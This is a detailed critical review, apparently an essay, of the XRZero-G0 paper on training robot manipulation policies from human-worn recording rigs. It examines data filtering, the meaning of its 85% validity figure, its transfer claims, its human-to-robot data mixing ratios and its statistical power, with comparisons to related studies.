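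An experiment in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared deleting mislabeled recordings with correcting their labels. A policy trained on all the recordings, including those with wrong labels, had an average success rate of 73.8%. Deleting the recordings that the audit flagged raised the rate to 78.8%, and correcting their labels raised it to 90%. Deletion also removed examples of good movements, and the success rate for placing objects was only 40% afterward. Deleting the recordings that another detection method flagged lowered the average from 73.8% to 67.5%.

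Labels should therefore get a separate check, preferably one that corrects mistakes. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate their labels are or who verified them.

### A check that appears only in the announcement

In its June announcement, X Square Robot divided the inspection into three levels. Two match steps in the paper: IK with joint and collision limits, and playback on a real robot. The announcement places playback at the "policy level", although no policy runs during open-loop playback. The remaining level, "multi-view geometric consistency", has no counterpart among the paper's four steps. The company says it suppresses mismatches between the video and the recorded movement.

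The announcement doesn't explain the check, but a standard version would use the recorded position of the gripper's tip to calculate where the tip should appear in the head camera's picture, then compare that point with where it actually appears. With a typical focal length of 600 pixels, a 1-centimetre error in the recorded position shifts the point by 10 pixels when the gripper is 60 centimetres from the camera.

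Such a check should catch tracking errors that the blur filter and IK may miss, because it compares the tracked position with the head camera's picture. A headset can misplace a gripper while still marking it as tracked, as the Quest did in the test by Ohkawa and colleagues. The video stays sharp during such an error, and the robot may well be able to reach the false position. X Square Robot may have added the check after April or left it out of the paper, and the company has published no results for it.

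### What the 85% figure could mean

Wang and colleagues summarize the quality of their pipeline with one figure, 85%, but describe it differently across the paper. In the abstract, the process "achieves an 85% data validity rate". In the description of the method, they give the rate as "up to 85%", which makes it a best case, and in the conclusion they call it an "85% deterministic spatial validity rate". The June announcement gives "around 85% under controlled experimental settings". In July, X Square Robot gave the same "up to 85%" for a product pipeline that also sends doubtful recordings to human reviewers.

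None of these versions defines what the percentage is a share of. If 85% is the share of episodes that survives filtering, 850 of every 1,000 raw episodes go into training, and how many of those would work on a robot is unknown. If it is the share of successful replays, the filters might have kept only 600 of the 1,000, of which about 510 would work. The number could also refer to frames or hours. The word "yield" in the announcement suggests the share that survives filtering, while the paper's definition of validity by successful replay suggests the share of successful replays.

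If the figure is a survival rate, a higher one isn't necessarily better, since a filter that removed nothing would score 100%. Losses at each step would be more informative. Heavy losses to blur would suggest that operators should slow down, and to IK, that they stand in the wrong place or the robot's reach is too short. Kallakuri criticizes robot-data pipelines in general for discarding recordings without keeping the reason, because users then can't tell whether a recording failed a check or was never made.

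The most important omission is a comparison of policies trained with and without the filtering. Wang and colleagues state that unchecked recordings weaken a policy, but they didn't test this with their own data. *Imitating What Works* (2026), which uses simulation to filter movements taken from human videos, provides some support for the claim. A policy's predictions became much worse when the rejected movements stayed in its training data.

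*Learning from the Best* (2026) reports the kind of experiment that is missing here. A robot trained on 200 demonstrations of pushing a block succeeded in 68% of 25 attempts. Training on only the 100 smoothest demonstrations raised that to 88%, while random selections of 100 averaged 59%. On a pick-and-place task, training on the smoothest 40 of 80 demonstrations gave the same 76% success rate as training on all 80. The gain on the first task is five extra successes, so chance may explain part of it, but training on the 50 or 150 smoothest demonstrations also beat training on the full set. Filtering can help, and how much it helps depends on how bad the original recordings are.

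### Replaying every recording in simulation

Simple AI replays every recording instead of a sample, which is practical because the robot is simulated. In *HiFi-UMI*, software first reconstructs the paths of the hands, which succeeds for 98% of recordings. A control program for the target robot then follows each path in simulation, and 98% of the reconstructed paths pass. Together, these rates imply that about 96% of raw recordings pass both steps. The simulation also rejects dynamically infeasible movements that a pose-by-pose IK check would miss, such as an acceleration too sharp for the motors.

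The 96% can't be compared directly with XRZero-G0's 85%. Simple AI's researchers describe the replay as a test of the robot's movement and mention no simulated cup or towel, so it presumably doesn't show whether a grasp holds. Their device also gives a spoken warning during recording if the picture is blurred or too dark, the operator moves too fast, or the hands leave the camera's view. If an operator starts again after a warning, the abandoned attempt may never count as a raw capture.

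Published validity rates differ so much in what they count that the percentages alone mean little:

| Source | Valid share | Share of what | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 85% or "up to 85%" | Unknown | Video filters, IK, and replay of a sample on a real robot |
| *HiFi-UMI* | About 96% | Raw captures | Path reconstruction and simulated replay of every path |
| Kallakuri | 31% | 157 pairings of a recording with a robot | Simulated object stays near its recorded path, without collisions |
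| *HuMI* | 30% | 20 recordings of one kneeling task | Reach and self-collision on one humanoid |

Simulation and physical replay would work well together. A laboratory could simulate every recording to remove impossible movements, then replay a sample on a real robot to estimate how often grasps fail.

### Showing the operator the robot's limits

Filters find an impossible movement only after someone has spent time recording it. *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) shows the operator the problem during the recording. Its handheld gripper copies the Robotiq 2F-85, a common industrial gripper, and carries a Quest 3 controller. The operator wears the headset and sees a virtual robot arm at the real table. The software uses QR codes at the corners of the table to position the arm's base. As the gripper moves, IK calculates the matching joint angles and the virtual arm follows. If the operator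 reaches too far, the arm visibly fails to keep up, and the operator can choose another way to do the task.

Five people with little experience of steering robots tested the system by each moving a box ten times with the virtual arm and ten times without it. Episodes with joint-limit violations fell from 16 of 50 without the arm to 3 of 50 with it, and episodes with excessive joint speeds fell from 29 to 11. The participants also moved more slowly on average with the arm in view, which probably explains much of the drop in speed violations and reduces the number of recordings per hour.

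The study can't separate the effect of the virtual arm from the effect of aligning the starting pose. Participants lined up the gripper with the robot's starting pose before each episode when the arm was switched on, but were only told to start from about the same place each time when it was off. A bad starting pose can make a joint run out of range later, so the alignment may account for part of the benefit.

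Live feedback also helped in other experiments. Yin and colleagues mounted a phone on a gripper. The phone showed a virtual arm and vibrated when the movement broke a limit. A real robot then completed 16 of 20 replays, compared with 10 of 20 for recordings made without the feedback. Most of the gain came from tossing, where successes rose from 2 to 6 out of 10. The remaining failures happened during the flick of the wrist that releases the block, which is too quick for a person to react to a warning. In *HuMI*, a live preview of the humanoid eliminated the reach and collision failures on the kneeling task, as people learned to hold the grasping hand further from the body.

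None of the three groups compared policies trained on guided and unguided recordings, so the benefit of guidance for the finished robot is still unmeasured. Guidance also ties the recording session to a particular robot, and RUMI's QR codes take time to set up in each new place. But XRZero-G0's operators already wear a headset that could probably display a virtual arm, and the pipeline already has the robot model and the IK software. Recordings would still need checking afterward, because even with the arm in view, 11 of RUMI's 50 episodes required joint speeds the robot couldn't reach.

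## What robots learned from human recordings alone

Wang and colleagues trained policies to pick up food and arrange flowers using only human recordings of those tasks, with no teleoperated episodes. In the results they highlight, X Square Robot's own model, Wall-OSS, succeeded in 60% to 75% of attempts.

### The robots and the base models

Both test robots have two arms. Wang and colleagues describe CX001 as more dexterous and EX001 as built for heavier loads and a larger workspace. They don't give either robot's reach, payload or number of joints, so it is hard to judge how much the two differ.

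The policies started from VLAs already trained on large amounts of robot data. According to *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), X Square Robot built Wall-OSS on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on a collection of more than 10,000 hours. The collection combines recordings from the company's own robots, public robot datasets such as AgiBot World, and questions and answers about images. The company's robots ranged from desktop arms to wheeled humanoids, and their tasks included cleaning kitchens and moving objects from place to place. One of the public datasets consists of two-armed UMI recordings, so Wall-OSS had already been trained on some robot-free data. Wang and colleagues don't say whether CX001 or EX001 had supplied any of the company's data.

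The American model π0 has a similar history. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) report in *π0* that they trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, covering 68 tasks and seven robot configurations. Two-armed robots supplied about 88% of the time steps in the team's own recordings. Most of these robots had a camera on each wrist and one on the base, close to the three views that XRZero-G0 records. The later π0.5 also learned from about 400 hours of recordings by mobile robots in real homes, along with data from other robots and the web.

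"Robot-free" therefore describes only the last stage of training, in which the policy learns a particular task. That stage is comparatively short. Wang and colleagues report that a simple task takes 15 seconds on average with their rig, so 500 episodes would amount to about two hours.

The earlier training can make a large difference. Zhai and colleagues trained several models on 500 demonstrations of placing a cup on a plate. Wall-OSS and π0 succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, while Diffusion Policy, which had no earlier training, succeeded in fewer than 20%. Diffusion Policy is also a smaller model with a different design, so earlier training may not explain the whole gap. Black and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training two versions of π0 on new tasks, one with earlier training on robot data and one without. The version with that earlier training often did better, sometimes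 scoring twice as high.

### Replaying a person's movements

Wang and colleagues first had CX001 and EX001 replay recorded gripper paths. They report that the replay was precise and conclude that the recordings are "functionally equivalent" to teleoperation data. They don't report how many paths they replayed, which tasks the paths came from or how far the grippers strayed from them.

Even a perfect replay wouldn't justify that conclusion, because a policy has to learn more than a path. In the notation of Black and colleagues, π0 learns

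p(A_t | o_t)

where A_t is the next 50 actions and o_t is what the policy receives at time t: the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. Because a replay is open-loop, it can confirm that the robot is able to carry out A_t, but not that the recorded o_t resembles what the policy will receive on the robot.

One reason to expect differences is that the head camera films a person's forearms during recording but metal arms during the test. A policy that learned to judge the distance to a banana partly from the position of the operator's sleeve would lose that cue on the robot.

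Another difference is that the rig doesn't record joint angles. Software can calculate them from the gripper's path, but an arm with seven joints can usually hold its gripper in the same pose with the elbow in many positions. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they gave π0 calculated angles, some other measurement or zeros.

Motor delay affects training too. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second with a lag of 100 milliseconds is 2 centimetres behind its commanded position. Teleoperation data pairs each command with a picture of the gripper's actual position, so a policy can learn to allow for the lag. Human recordings don't contain this lag, so a policy can't learn about it from them. A replay can hide the problem because the gripper still follows the right path, only slightly late.

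A policy also has to recover from its own mistakes, such as pushing the banana aside during a failed grasp. Black and colleagues argue that training only on high-quality demonstrations doesn't teach this, because they contain few mistakes. Teleoperators make mistakes like the robot's and then correct them. People using their own arms also make mistakes, but probably less often and in different ways.

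Wang and colleagues contradict the claim that robot-free data is equivalent to real-robot data when they explain their training method. They write that robot-free data "inherently lacks" information about a particular robot's physical behaviour, such as its motor delays and friction, and that real-robot data must supply it.

A direct test would be to train one policy on human recordings and another on the same number of teleoperated episodes, then compare their success rates. The paper reports two separate experiments that together come close to this. Wall-OSS succeeded in 75% of attempts at "Grasp Banana" after training on 500 human recordings, and in 75% of attempts at "Picking Bananas" after training on 500 teleoperated episodes. If the two experiments had the same setup, these results are much better evidence of equivalence than the replay, at least for picking up bananas. Wang and colleagues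 don't compare the results or say whether the setups matched.

### Grasping grapes, an eggplant and a banana

For the grasping tests, Wang and colleagues chose three foods with different shapes and trained Wall-OSS and π0 on 300 to 500 human recordings. Both models improved with more recordings. After training on 500, Wall-OSS succeeded in 75% of attempts with the eggplant and the banana.

Wang and colleagues call the improvement linear and discuss it under the heading "scaling laws". The range is too narrow to support either description, because the amount of data less than doubles and many different curves look straight over so short a range.

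Suppose, for illustration, that a policy succeeded in 55% of attempts after 300 recordings and 75% after 500. On a straight line, it would reach 65% after 400 recordings and 100% after 750. But the failure rate might instead follow a power law, as errors often do in machine learning:

failure rate = 45% × (300/n)^1.15

where n is the number of recordings. This curve also gives success rates of 55% at 300 and 75% at 500. At 400 it gives about 68%, only 3 percentage points from the straight line, and a few dozen attempts per policy could not detect that difference. At 750, however, it gives 84% instead of 100%. A laboratory deciding whether to record another thousand episodes needs to know which curve is right, and tests between 300 and 500 can't tell it. More recordings probably did help, but that is a much weaker finding than a scaling law.

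The tests also lack a result for zero recordings, so it's unclear how much of the 75% came from the human recordings and how much Wall-OSS could already do. Zhai and colleagues tested Wall-OSS on putting fruit into containers without any training specific to that task. It averaged 85% task progress when the objects and containers had appeared in its earlier training, and 61% when they were new. Task progress gives credit for partly finished attempts, so these figures aren't success rates, and the robot and setup may have differed from those in the XRZero-G0 tests. Still, the results suggest that Wall-OSS might have picked up some of the bananas before any training on XRZero-G0 recordings.

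X Square Robot has since raised this problem itself. Its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, on a later version of the model, criticizes the field for almost always testing VLAs only after training them on the task in question. Such tests can't show whether the earlier training already produces working robot behaviour or just gives the model a better starting point. The same criticism applies to the grasping tests, which could easily have included the untouched base model on the same three foods.

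Wang and colleagues credit the 75% to Wall-OSS's "superior 3D spatial alignment", but a success rate can't show that. Any advantage over π0 may have a simpler explanation. Wall-OSS had trained on X Square Robot's own machines, while π0 had trained mostly on Physical Intelligence's. If CX001 and EX001 resemble X Square Robot's earlier machines, Wall-OSS started with an advantage unrelated to how it handles three-dimensional space.

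The scoring also matters because the company was comparing its own model with a competitor's. For the original Wall-OSS experiments, Zhai and colleagues used outside evaluators who followed a written scoring guide and didn't know which model they were testing. Wang and colleagues don't mention any such precaution, or say whether the robot was tested with the same foods, on the same table and in the same room as in the recordings. Success under the same conditions would be much less useful than success in an unfamiliar kitchen.

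### Arranging flowers at two heights

Flower arranging is a harder test because it takes several steps and both arms. Wang and colleagues trained policies on up to 2,000 human recordings and tested them with the robot at two heights. With all 2,000 recordings, Wall-OSS succeeded in 70% of attempts at 0.40 metres and 60% at 0.45 metres, a height the researchers describe as unseen.

This is the best evidence in the paper that human recordings can be enough for a difficult task. Wall-OSS may have learned to grasp and move things in earlier training, but it is unlikely to succeed at arranging flowers 70% of the time without having learned that task. Testing the base model with zero recordings would still have been useful to confirm that it fails.

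Wang and colleagues also argue that a robot on a fixed base records from a single height, so its policy fails when the height changes, whereas a person wearing the rig moves around, which teaches the policy to cope with different heights.

The geometry makes this plausible. Suppose a head camera is 60 centimetres above a table and sees a vase 45 degrees below the horizontal. The horizontal distance to the vase is

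d = h / tan(45°) = h

or 60 centimetres, where h is the camera's height above the table. If the camera never moves, a vase at that point in the picture is always 60 centimetres away, and the policy can learn this as a fixed rule. Now raise the robot by 5 centimetres. A vase at the same point in the picture is now 65 centimetres away, and the table is 5 centimetres lower relative to the arms. A policy that follows the old rule will stop 5 centimetres short and 5 centimetres too high, which is enough to miss the vase.

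When an operator leans, straightens up and steps around, the same point in the picture corresponds to many different distances. The fixed rule then produces errors during training, so the policy has to rely on a cue that still works, such as the visible gap between the flower and the vase. The wrist cameras help because their view of the last few centimetres depends very little on the robot's height.

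But the experiment doesn't show that the operator's movement made the difference, because it has no control policy trained on teleoperated flower arranging at 0.40 metres and then tested at both heights. If that policy's success rate fell from 70% to 10%, the result would strongly support Wang and colleagues' explanation. If it fell only to 60%, the 5-centimetre change would be too small to affect either kind of policy much. The paper's experiments on mixing data include teleoperation-trained policies, but Wang and colleagues don't report testing those at different heights.

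Results from Zhai and colleagues give some reason to think the teleoperated policy would do well. They trained models to collect waste, using roughly 1,000 demonstrations, and tested them in a new environment. Diffusion Policy's success rate fell from 80% to zero, but Wall-OSS and π0 both stayed above 80%. The demonstrations presumably came from a robot, though the test changed the surroundings rather than the height. The results suggest that broad earlier training can protect a policy from the brittleness that Wang and colleagues blame on teleoperation. Such training may also explain part of the 60% at 0.45 metres.

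It is also unclear in what sense 0.45 metres was unseen. The training data came from people, so the relevant height is that of their cameras and hands above the table. Bending forward by about 20 degrees at the hips lowers an adult's head by roughly 5 centimetres, and operators differ in height by more than that. If the recordings covered the equivalent of both robot heights, the policy was working within the range of its training data. That would fit Wang and colleagues' explanation but would make the result a less impressive test of an unfamiliar height. They don't report the range of heights in the recordings.

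Performance may not have dropped at all. With ten attempts at each height, the difference between 70% and 60% would be one success. A larger test at heights 10 or 20 centimetres apart would give a much better measure of how large a height difference the robot can handle. In its June announcement, X Square Robot made the broader claim of better generalization across robot poses, table heights and viewpoints. Of these variations, the paper gives success rates only for the two heights.

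### Transfer from one robot to another

The grasping and flower results involve one kind of zero-shot transfer, from a person to a robot that had no demonstrations of the task. Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that their dataset of over 2,000 hours enabled zero-shot transfer to two structurally different robots.

As evidence, Wang and colleagues present picture sequences of CX001 and EX001 carrying out four tasks, including handling soft objects and using tools in sequence. The pictures show that the robots completed these tasks at least once, but the researchers report no success rates, so readers can't tell how often the robots succeeded or whether one did better than the other.

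The policies in the pictures had also trained on real-robot data, in the 1:1 mix of 500 human recordings and 500 teleoperated episodes. Wang and colleagues don't say which robot supplied the teleoperated episodes, and the claim of zero-shot transfer depends on this. If all 500 came from CX001, then EX001 had no demonstrations of the task and its success was a real transfer between robots. If each robot supplied its own, neither transfer was zero-shot. Their description of the method suggests this second, less impressive reading, because the real-robot data is meant to adapt the policy to the "target hardware", meaning the robot that will do the work.

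The experiments don't test the full dataset. Wang and colleagues describe training on hundreds or thousands of episodes of particular tasks. Even the 2,000 flower recordings would total only about 39 hours if each lasted 70 seconds, the average they give for a hard task. It is therefore still unknown whether training on the full dataset helps a policy move to a new robot.

X Square Robot's announcement and The Robot Report both made stronger claims than the paper. The company said that policies trained on mixed data can transfer to "unseen robot platforms without task-specific fine-tuning", though it limited this to the settings it had evaluated. The Robot Report reported the company's claim as transfer to "entirely unseen robotic platforms", without that limit. The paper reports tests on two robots, both with the rig's own grippers, and doesn't establish that either was unseen.

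Some transfer between arms is quite likely, since the policy outputs gripper poses and UMI's cup policy also worked on a second make of arm. To show the same for XRZero-G0, X Square Robot would need to train a policy with teleoperated episodes from CX001 only, keep EX001's recordings out of the base model's earlier training, and count the policy's successes on both robots. A simpler test would be to take the policies trained only on human recordings and run them on both robots, since no teleoperated episodes of the task could then favour either one.

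## Mixing human recordings with real-robot data

Wang and colleagues report that a policy trained on 500 human recordings and 50 teleoperated episodes performed about as well as one trained on 500 teleoperated episodes. This is the most prominent result in the XRZero-G0 paper, and X Square Robot called it a "10:1 mixing law" in its June announcement.

### Why a few robot episodes might be enough

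Wang and colleagues expect a policy to learn different things from the two kinds of data. Human recordings are cheap enough to cover many rooms, objects and ways of moving, so a policcan learn from them what a crumpled towel looks like and where to grasp it. Teleoperated episodes show how a particular robot responds to commands, including its motor lag, joint friction and joint limits. The researchers call the combined effect "few-shot physical anchoring", meaning that a small number of robot episodes adapts a general skill to a particular machine.

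This is plausible because a motor delay takes far fewer episodes to learn than the many ways a towel can lie. At 30 frames per second, 50 one-minute teleoperated episodes would contain 90,000 frames, and nearly every frame recorded during movement would reflect the same delay. But the episodes would include only 50 starting positions of the towel.

Friction and joint limits are less convincing examples. The policy outputs gripper poses, and the robot's own controllers calculate the motor effort needed to reach them, which compensates for most of the friction. For joint limits, the inverse kinematics check has already removed human movements that a robot can't copy.

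The explanation leaves out the visual differences between robot episodes and human recordings. Robot episodes show metal arms where the human recordings show sleeves. The robot's own cameras recorded them, probably in the room where the tests took place. The 50 episodes may therefore help mainly by teaching the policy what its camera images will look like. If so, a laboratory might get much of the benefit by editing robot arms into the human videos. DexUMI, one of the earlier systems that Wang and colleagues review, already edits video to make a human hand look more like a robot's. A laboratory could test how much of the anchoring is visual by training one policy on edited videos and another on the originals, with no robot episodes in either set.

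### The three training sets

In the mixing experiments, Wang and colleagues compared three datasets on five tasks. They don't say whether the numbers apply to each task or to all five together, but each task presumably had its own set.

| Training set | Teleoperated episodes | Human recordings | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 0 | 500 | Reference |
| 1:1 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | Can human recordings improve on a full set of robot data? |
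| 10:1 | 50 | 500 | 550 | Can human recordings replace 90% of the robot data? |

The researchers report that training on the 1:1 set improved results on all five tasks. Their main example is putting a flower into a vase, which requires precision. Wall-OSS succeeded in 50% of attempts with the baseline set and 75% with the 1:1 set.

With the 10:1 set, Wall-OSS folded a towel in 87.5% of attempts and picked up bananas in 75%, the same rates as the baseline. Wang and colleagues head this part of the paper "Zero-Degradation Cost-Substitution", but in summarizing all the results they write only that the 10:1 policy could "match or closely approach" the baseline. It presumably did a little worse in some cases.

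The two findings also suggest that although 50 robot episodes may be enough to match the baseline, adding more still helped. The researchers don't discuss this. If the 1:1 set beat the baseline on every task and the 10:1 set only matched it on towels and bananas, then the 1:1 set also beat the 10:1 set on those tasks. Both sets contain 500 human recordings, so the difference must come from the 1:1 set's 450 additional robot episodes.

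### The missing comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested three training sets: 500 robot episodes alone, 500 robot episodes with 500 human recordings, and 50 robot episodes with 500 human recordings. They did not test 50 robot episodes alone, which is the most important control for the 10:1 result.

Wall-OSS had trained on thousands of hours of robot data before these experiments, so it might learn to pick up a banana from 50 new robot episodes without any human recordings. If those 50 episodes alone also gave 75%, the 500 human recordings would have added nothing measurable, whereas a result of 20% would mean the recordings accounted for most of the 75%.

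A simple model shows how little the matching scores reveal. Suppose the success rate depends on an effective number of episodes

N = R + vH

where R is the number of robot episodes, H the number of human recordings, and v the value of one human recording measured in robot episodes. If the 10:1 set matches the baseline because both have the same N, then 50 + 500v = 500, and v is 0.9. Each human recording would be worth nine-tenths of a robot episode. But if Wall-OSS reaches its best performance on the task with 50 robot episodes, v could be zero and the scores would still match.

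Neither case is anchoring. Anchoring means that the first few robot episodes are worth much more than later ones, provided that plenty of human recordings accompany them. To show it, a laboratory would have to find that 50 robot episodes alone do badly, 500 human recordings alone also do badly, and the two together do well. The banana results offer some evidence against the second condition. Wall-OSS also succeeded in 75% of attempts in the separate "Grasp Banana" test, which used 500 human recordings and no robot episodes of the task. If the two banana tests had the same setup, the 50 robot episodes made no visible difference.

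The 1:1 result needs to be compared with a policy trained on 1,000 robot episodes, because the 1:1 set is twice the size of the baseline. Wang and colleagues say they designed the comparison so that differences in the total amount of data wouldn't affect it, but this is roughly true only of the 10:1 set, which has 550 episodes against the baseline's 500. If a policy trained on 1,000 robot episodes improved as much or more, the 1:1 gain would come from the quantity of data and not from any special contribution of human recordings. Adding human recordings would still be useful to a laboratory that can't collect another 500 robot episodes, but the result wouldn't support the researchers' description of them as a "cognitive amplifier".

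Training time could also matter. If each policy went through its data the same number of times, the 1:1 policy received twice as many updates as the baseline. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of training steps. Training the baseline for as many steps as the 1:1 policy would show whether training time made a difference, and would require no new recordings.

### How much chance could explain

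Wang and colleagues don't state how many attempts each percentage is based on. The rates they quote for Wall-OSS in these experiments (50%, 75% and 87.5%) are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests 8 or 16 attempts per policy, though a larger multiple of eight, such as 40, is also possible. The calculations below assume 8 or 16.

| Assumed attempts per policy | 95% interval for a score of 87.5% | p-value for 50% against 75% |
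|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47% to 99.7% | 0.61 |
| 16 | 62% to 98% | 0.27 |
| 40 | 73% to 96% | 0.04 |

The interval, calculated by the exact binomial method, gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the score. The p-value, from Fisher's exact test, is the chance of a difference at least this large between two equally good policies. With 16 attempts each, the improvement on the flower task would be from 8 successes to 12, and equally good policies would differ by at least that much in about 27% of tests. A laboratory would need about 58 attempts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 50% to 75%.

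The gains on all five tasks are better evidence than the flower result alone. If the extra recordings had no effect and ties were impossible, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five tasks improving. So it's fairly likely that the 1:1 set helped, though how much is uncertain. Training also involves random choices, so two policies trained on the same data can perform differently, and the researchers don't report training any policy more than once.

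Small tests are a bigger problem for the 10:1 result because the claim is that performance did not change, and a test with few attempts can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the baseline policy's true success rate is 85% and the 10:1 policy's is 65%. With eight attempts each, the 10:1 policy would still match or beat the baseline about a quarter of the time.

If both policies folded the towel in 14 of 16 attempts, the 95% interval for the difference in their success rates would be about plus or minus 25 percentage points. Ruling out a loss of 10 points would take roughly 170 attempts per policy, assuming both really succeed 87.5% of the time. The published scores are therefore compatible with both equal performance and a loss that would matter in practice.

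### Why two ratios don't make a law

A mixing law would predict the success rate for untested combinations of human and robot data. A ratio alone can't do this, because the amounts matter too. Ten human recordings and one robot episode also make 10:1, but nobody would expect them to train a policy as well as 500 recordings and 50 episodes. The experiments also don't show what happens at 5:1 or 50:1.

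They don't identify a best ratio either. Wang and colleagues use "optimal" for the 1:1 set in one caption, while the abstract recommends 10:1. Both can be reasonable choices, because the first gave higher success and the second needs far fewer robot episodes. Which one is better depends on what a laboratory can spend. Let S(R, H) be the success rate with R robot episodes and H human recordings, and let c_R and c_H be the price of each. For a fixed budget, the best mix usually satisfies

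(∂S/∂R) / c_R = (∂S/∂H) / c_H

which means that the last dollar spent on robot episodes raises the success rate as much as the last dollar spent on human recordings. If robot episodes give more improvement per dollar, the laboratory should buy more of them. Finding this balance requires knowing how quickly S changes in each direction, and three training sets are too few to measure that.

A better experiment would vary both amounts. For example, a laboratory could combine 0, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 robot episodes with 0, 500 or 2,000 human recordings. That makes 21 combinations, including the base model without further training. Testing each one 58 times would take 1,218 attempts per task, or about 20 hours of robot time at one minute per attempt. Wang and colleagues plan finer experiments of this kind to find the smallest amount of robot data that works, so they don't present 50 episodes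 as the minimum.

X Square Robot also claims in its announcement that the method reduces the need for real-robot data "by up to 20×", but the experiment reduced it tenfold, from 500 episodes to 50. In the paper, the factor of 20 is how much more a robot episode costs than a human recording.

### Mixed together or one after the other

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the policy was trained on both human and robot data throughout or on the robot episodes only at the end, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know. In the description of the method, they train a model first on human recordings and then fine-tune it on a small share of robot data. In the description of the experiments, they refer to "mixed" training and to adding one kind of data to the other.

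The two procedures can give different policies. If training draws episodes at random from the 10:1 set, robot episodes make up 9% of the examples, or about 6 in a typical batch of 64. The policy might then mostly learn to act as if the robot had no motor delay. If the robot episodes come last, the policy adapts fully to the robot, but it may forget some of what it learned from the human recordings. A third option is to mix the data but draw the robot episodes more often. If each batch had equal numbers of robot and human examples, each robot episode would come up ten times as often as each human recording.

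Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, tested the order of training using other kinds of data. Co-training means learning from extra data alongside recordings from the robot that will do the work. The researchers, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 policies and tested them in about 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. Their own robot, with two Franka arms, supplied 523 hours of teleoperation. The extra data included 1,150 hours of recordings from 12 other robot setups.

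Those recordings resemble XRZero-G0's in that both contain explicit gripper movements made by a different body. Lin and colleagues compared three ways of adding them: mixing all the data from the start, training on the other robots' data first and then only on their own, and training on the other robots' data first and then on both. The second worked best, particularly for new tasks and unfamiliar surroundings. They suggest the final phase should let the policy specialize in the robot it will control. This supports the order in the XRZero-G0 method section, though a person wearing a rig may differ from a robot more than another robot does.

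The same study is a reason for caution about the 1:1 result. None of the added data produced a statistically significant improvement on tasks that the robot's own training data already covered, even with 650 simulated attempts per policy (50 at each of 13 tasks) under familiar conditions. Some of the added data did help when the lighting, textures or camera positions changed, when the task was new, and when the robot had to follow unfamiliar instructions.

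Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found gains on tasks for which they already had 500 robot episodes. This may be because their human recordings showed the same tasks, while the data from other robots in the Toyota study covered 924 tasks. The XRZero-G0 tests may also have included unfamiliar object positions or surroundings, where more varied data would help, but the paper doesn't describe the test conditions in enough detail to tell. Testing the baseline and the 1:1 policy in both a familiar and an unfamiliar room would show whether the human recordings add useful variety, as the researchers claim.

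Lin and colleagues also tried training a policy on human videos without recorded actions. Software assigned each short stretch of video a code based on how the picture changed, and the policy learned to predict these codes before training on robot actions. This helped when robot data was scarce, but the benefit shrank as robot data increased. The result fits the idea behind the 10:1 set, that human data matters most when robot data is scarce. It is only indirect evidence, because XRZero-G0 records the gripper's movements instead of inferring them from video.

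Learning the video codes in a separate first phase improved results on new tasks, but it also meant more training. The researchers then compared two policies that both trained on all the robot data and afterwards on data from the researchers' own robot alone. Only one had learned the video codes first, and it did no better than the other. They concluded that the earlier gain may have come from extra computation rather than from anything the policy learned about human movement. The same doubt applies to the 1:1 result until someone trains the baseline for longer.

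### Choosing which human recordings to add

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a separate group mostly at the University of Hong Kong, showed in *ReWeight* that two datasets with the same ratio of human to robot data can give very different results. They added human demonstrations to an equal number of robot episodes and used π0.5, one of the three models in the XRZero-G0 experiments. The human demonstrations came from EgoDex, a public collection of first-person video with estimated hand movements.

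Their method first trains a network to represent each moment of a demonstration using its recent images and the movements that follow. It then compares each human demonstration with every robot episode of the same task by matching up their moments so that the total difference is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. A human demonstration's score is its average difference from the five most similar robot episodes. If there are 50 robot episodes, the method keeps the 50 human demonstrations with the lowest scores.

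It then gives each moment a weight in training:

w = 0.5 + 0.5s

where s is 1 for the human moment most similar to the robot data and 0 for the least similar. A mistake on the least similar moment therefore counts half as much as a mistake on the most similar one, or on any robot example.

| Training data for π0.5 | Simulation, clean | Simulation, randomized | Real robot, clean | Real robot, changed lighting or added objects |
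|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot episodes only | 39% | 34% | 40% | 29% |
| Plus randomly chosen human demonstrations | 44% | 32% | 55% | 41% |
| Plus selected and weighted human demonstrations | 57% | 42% | 69% | 60% |

The simulated tests covered eight tasks in the clean setting and four in the randomized one, with 100 attempts per task. On the real robot, each policy had 80 attempts under clean conditions and 80 under changed ones. Under clean conditions, the real robot succeeded 32 times when trained on robot episodes alone and 55 times with the full method, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Training with randomly chosen demonstrations instead of selected ones gave 44 successes. The difference between 44 and 55 is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.10, but selection and weighting also did better than random choice in all three other settings.

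Random mixing improved on robot data alone in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the randomized simulation, success fell by two or three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Success there fell to 29% when Wang, Huang and colleagues added all the available human demonstrations, which is stronger evidence of a real decline but still not conclusive. Adding more human data clearly didn't help in that setting, even though human data is supposed to bring useful variety.

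A larger share of human data brings in more mismatched movements, which matters for any plan to use ten human recordings for each robot episode. XRZero-G0's recordings should contain fewer of these than EgoDex videos because the operator holds the same gripper as the robot, the headset measures the movement directly, and the software removes paths that the robot can't follow. The recordings still vary in usefulness. For example, an operator may fold a towel with a quick flick that is within the robot's reach but that the robot can't time correctly. A similarity score could give that recording less weight.

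The *ReWeight* experiments also show that reducing the weight of all human data isn't a good substitute for selecting good demonstrations. With selected demonstrations, cutting every human weight from 1.0 to 0.4 lowered average success in the clean simulation from 52% to 45%. Well-chosen human recordings apparently should be weighted nearly as heavily as robot episodes.

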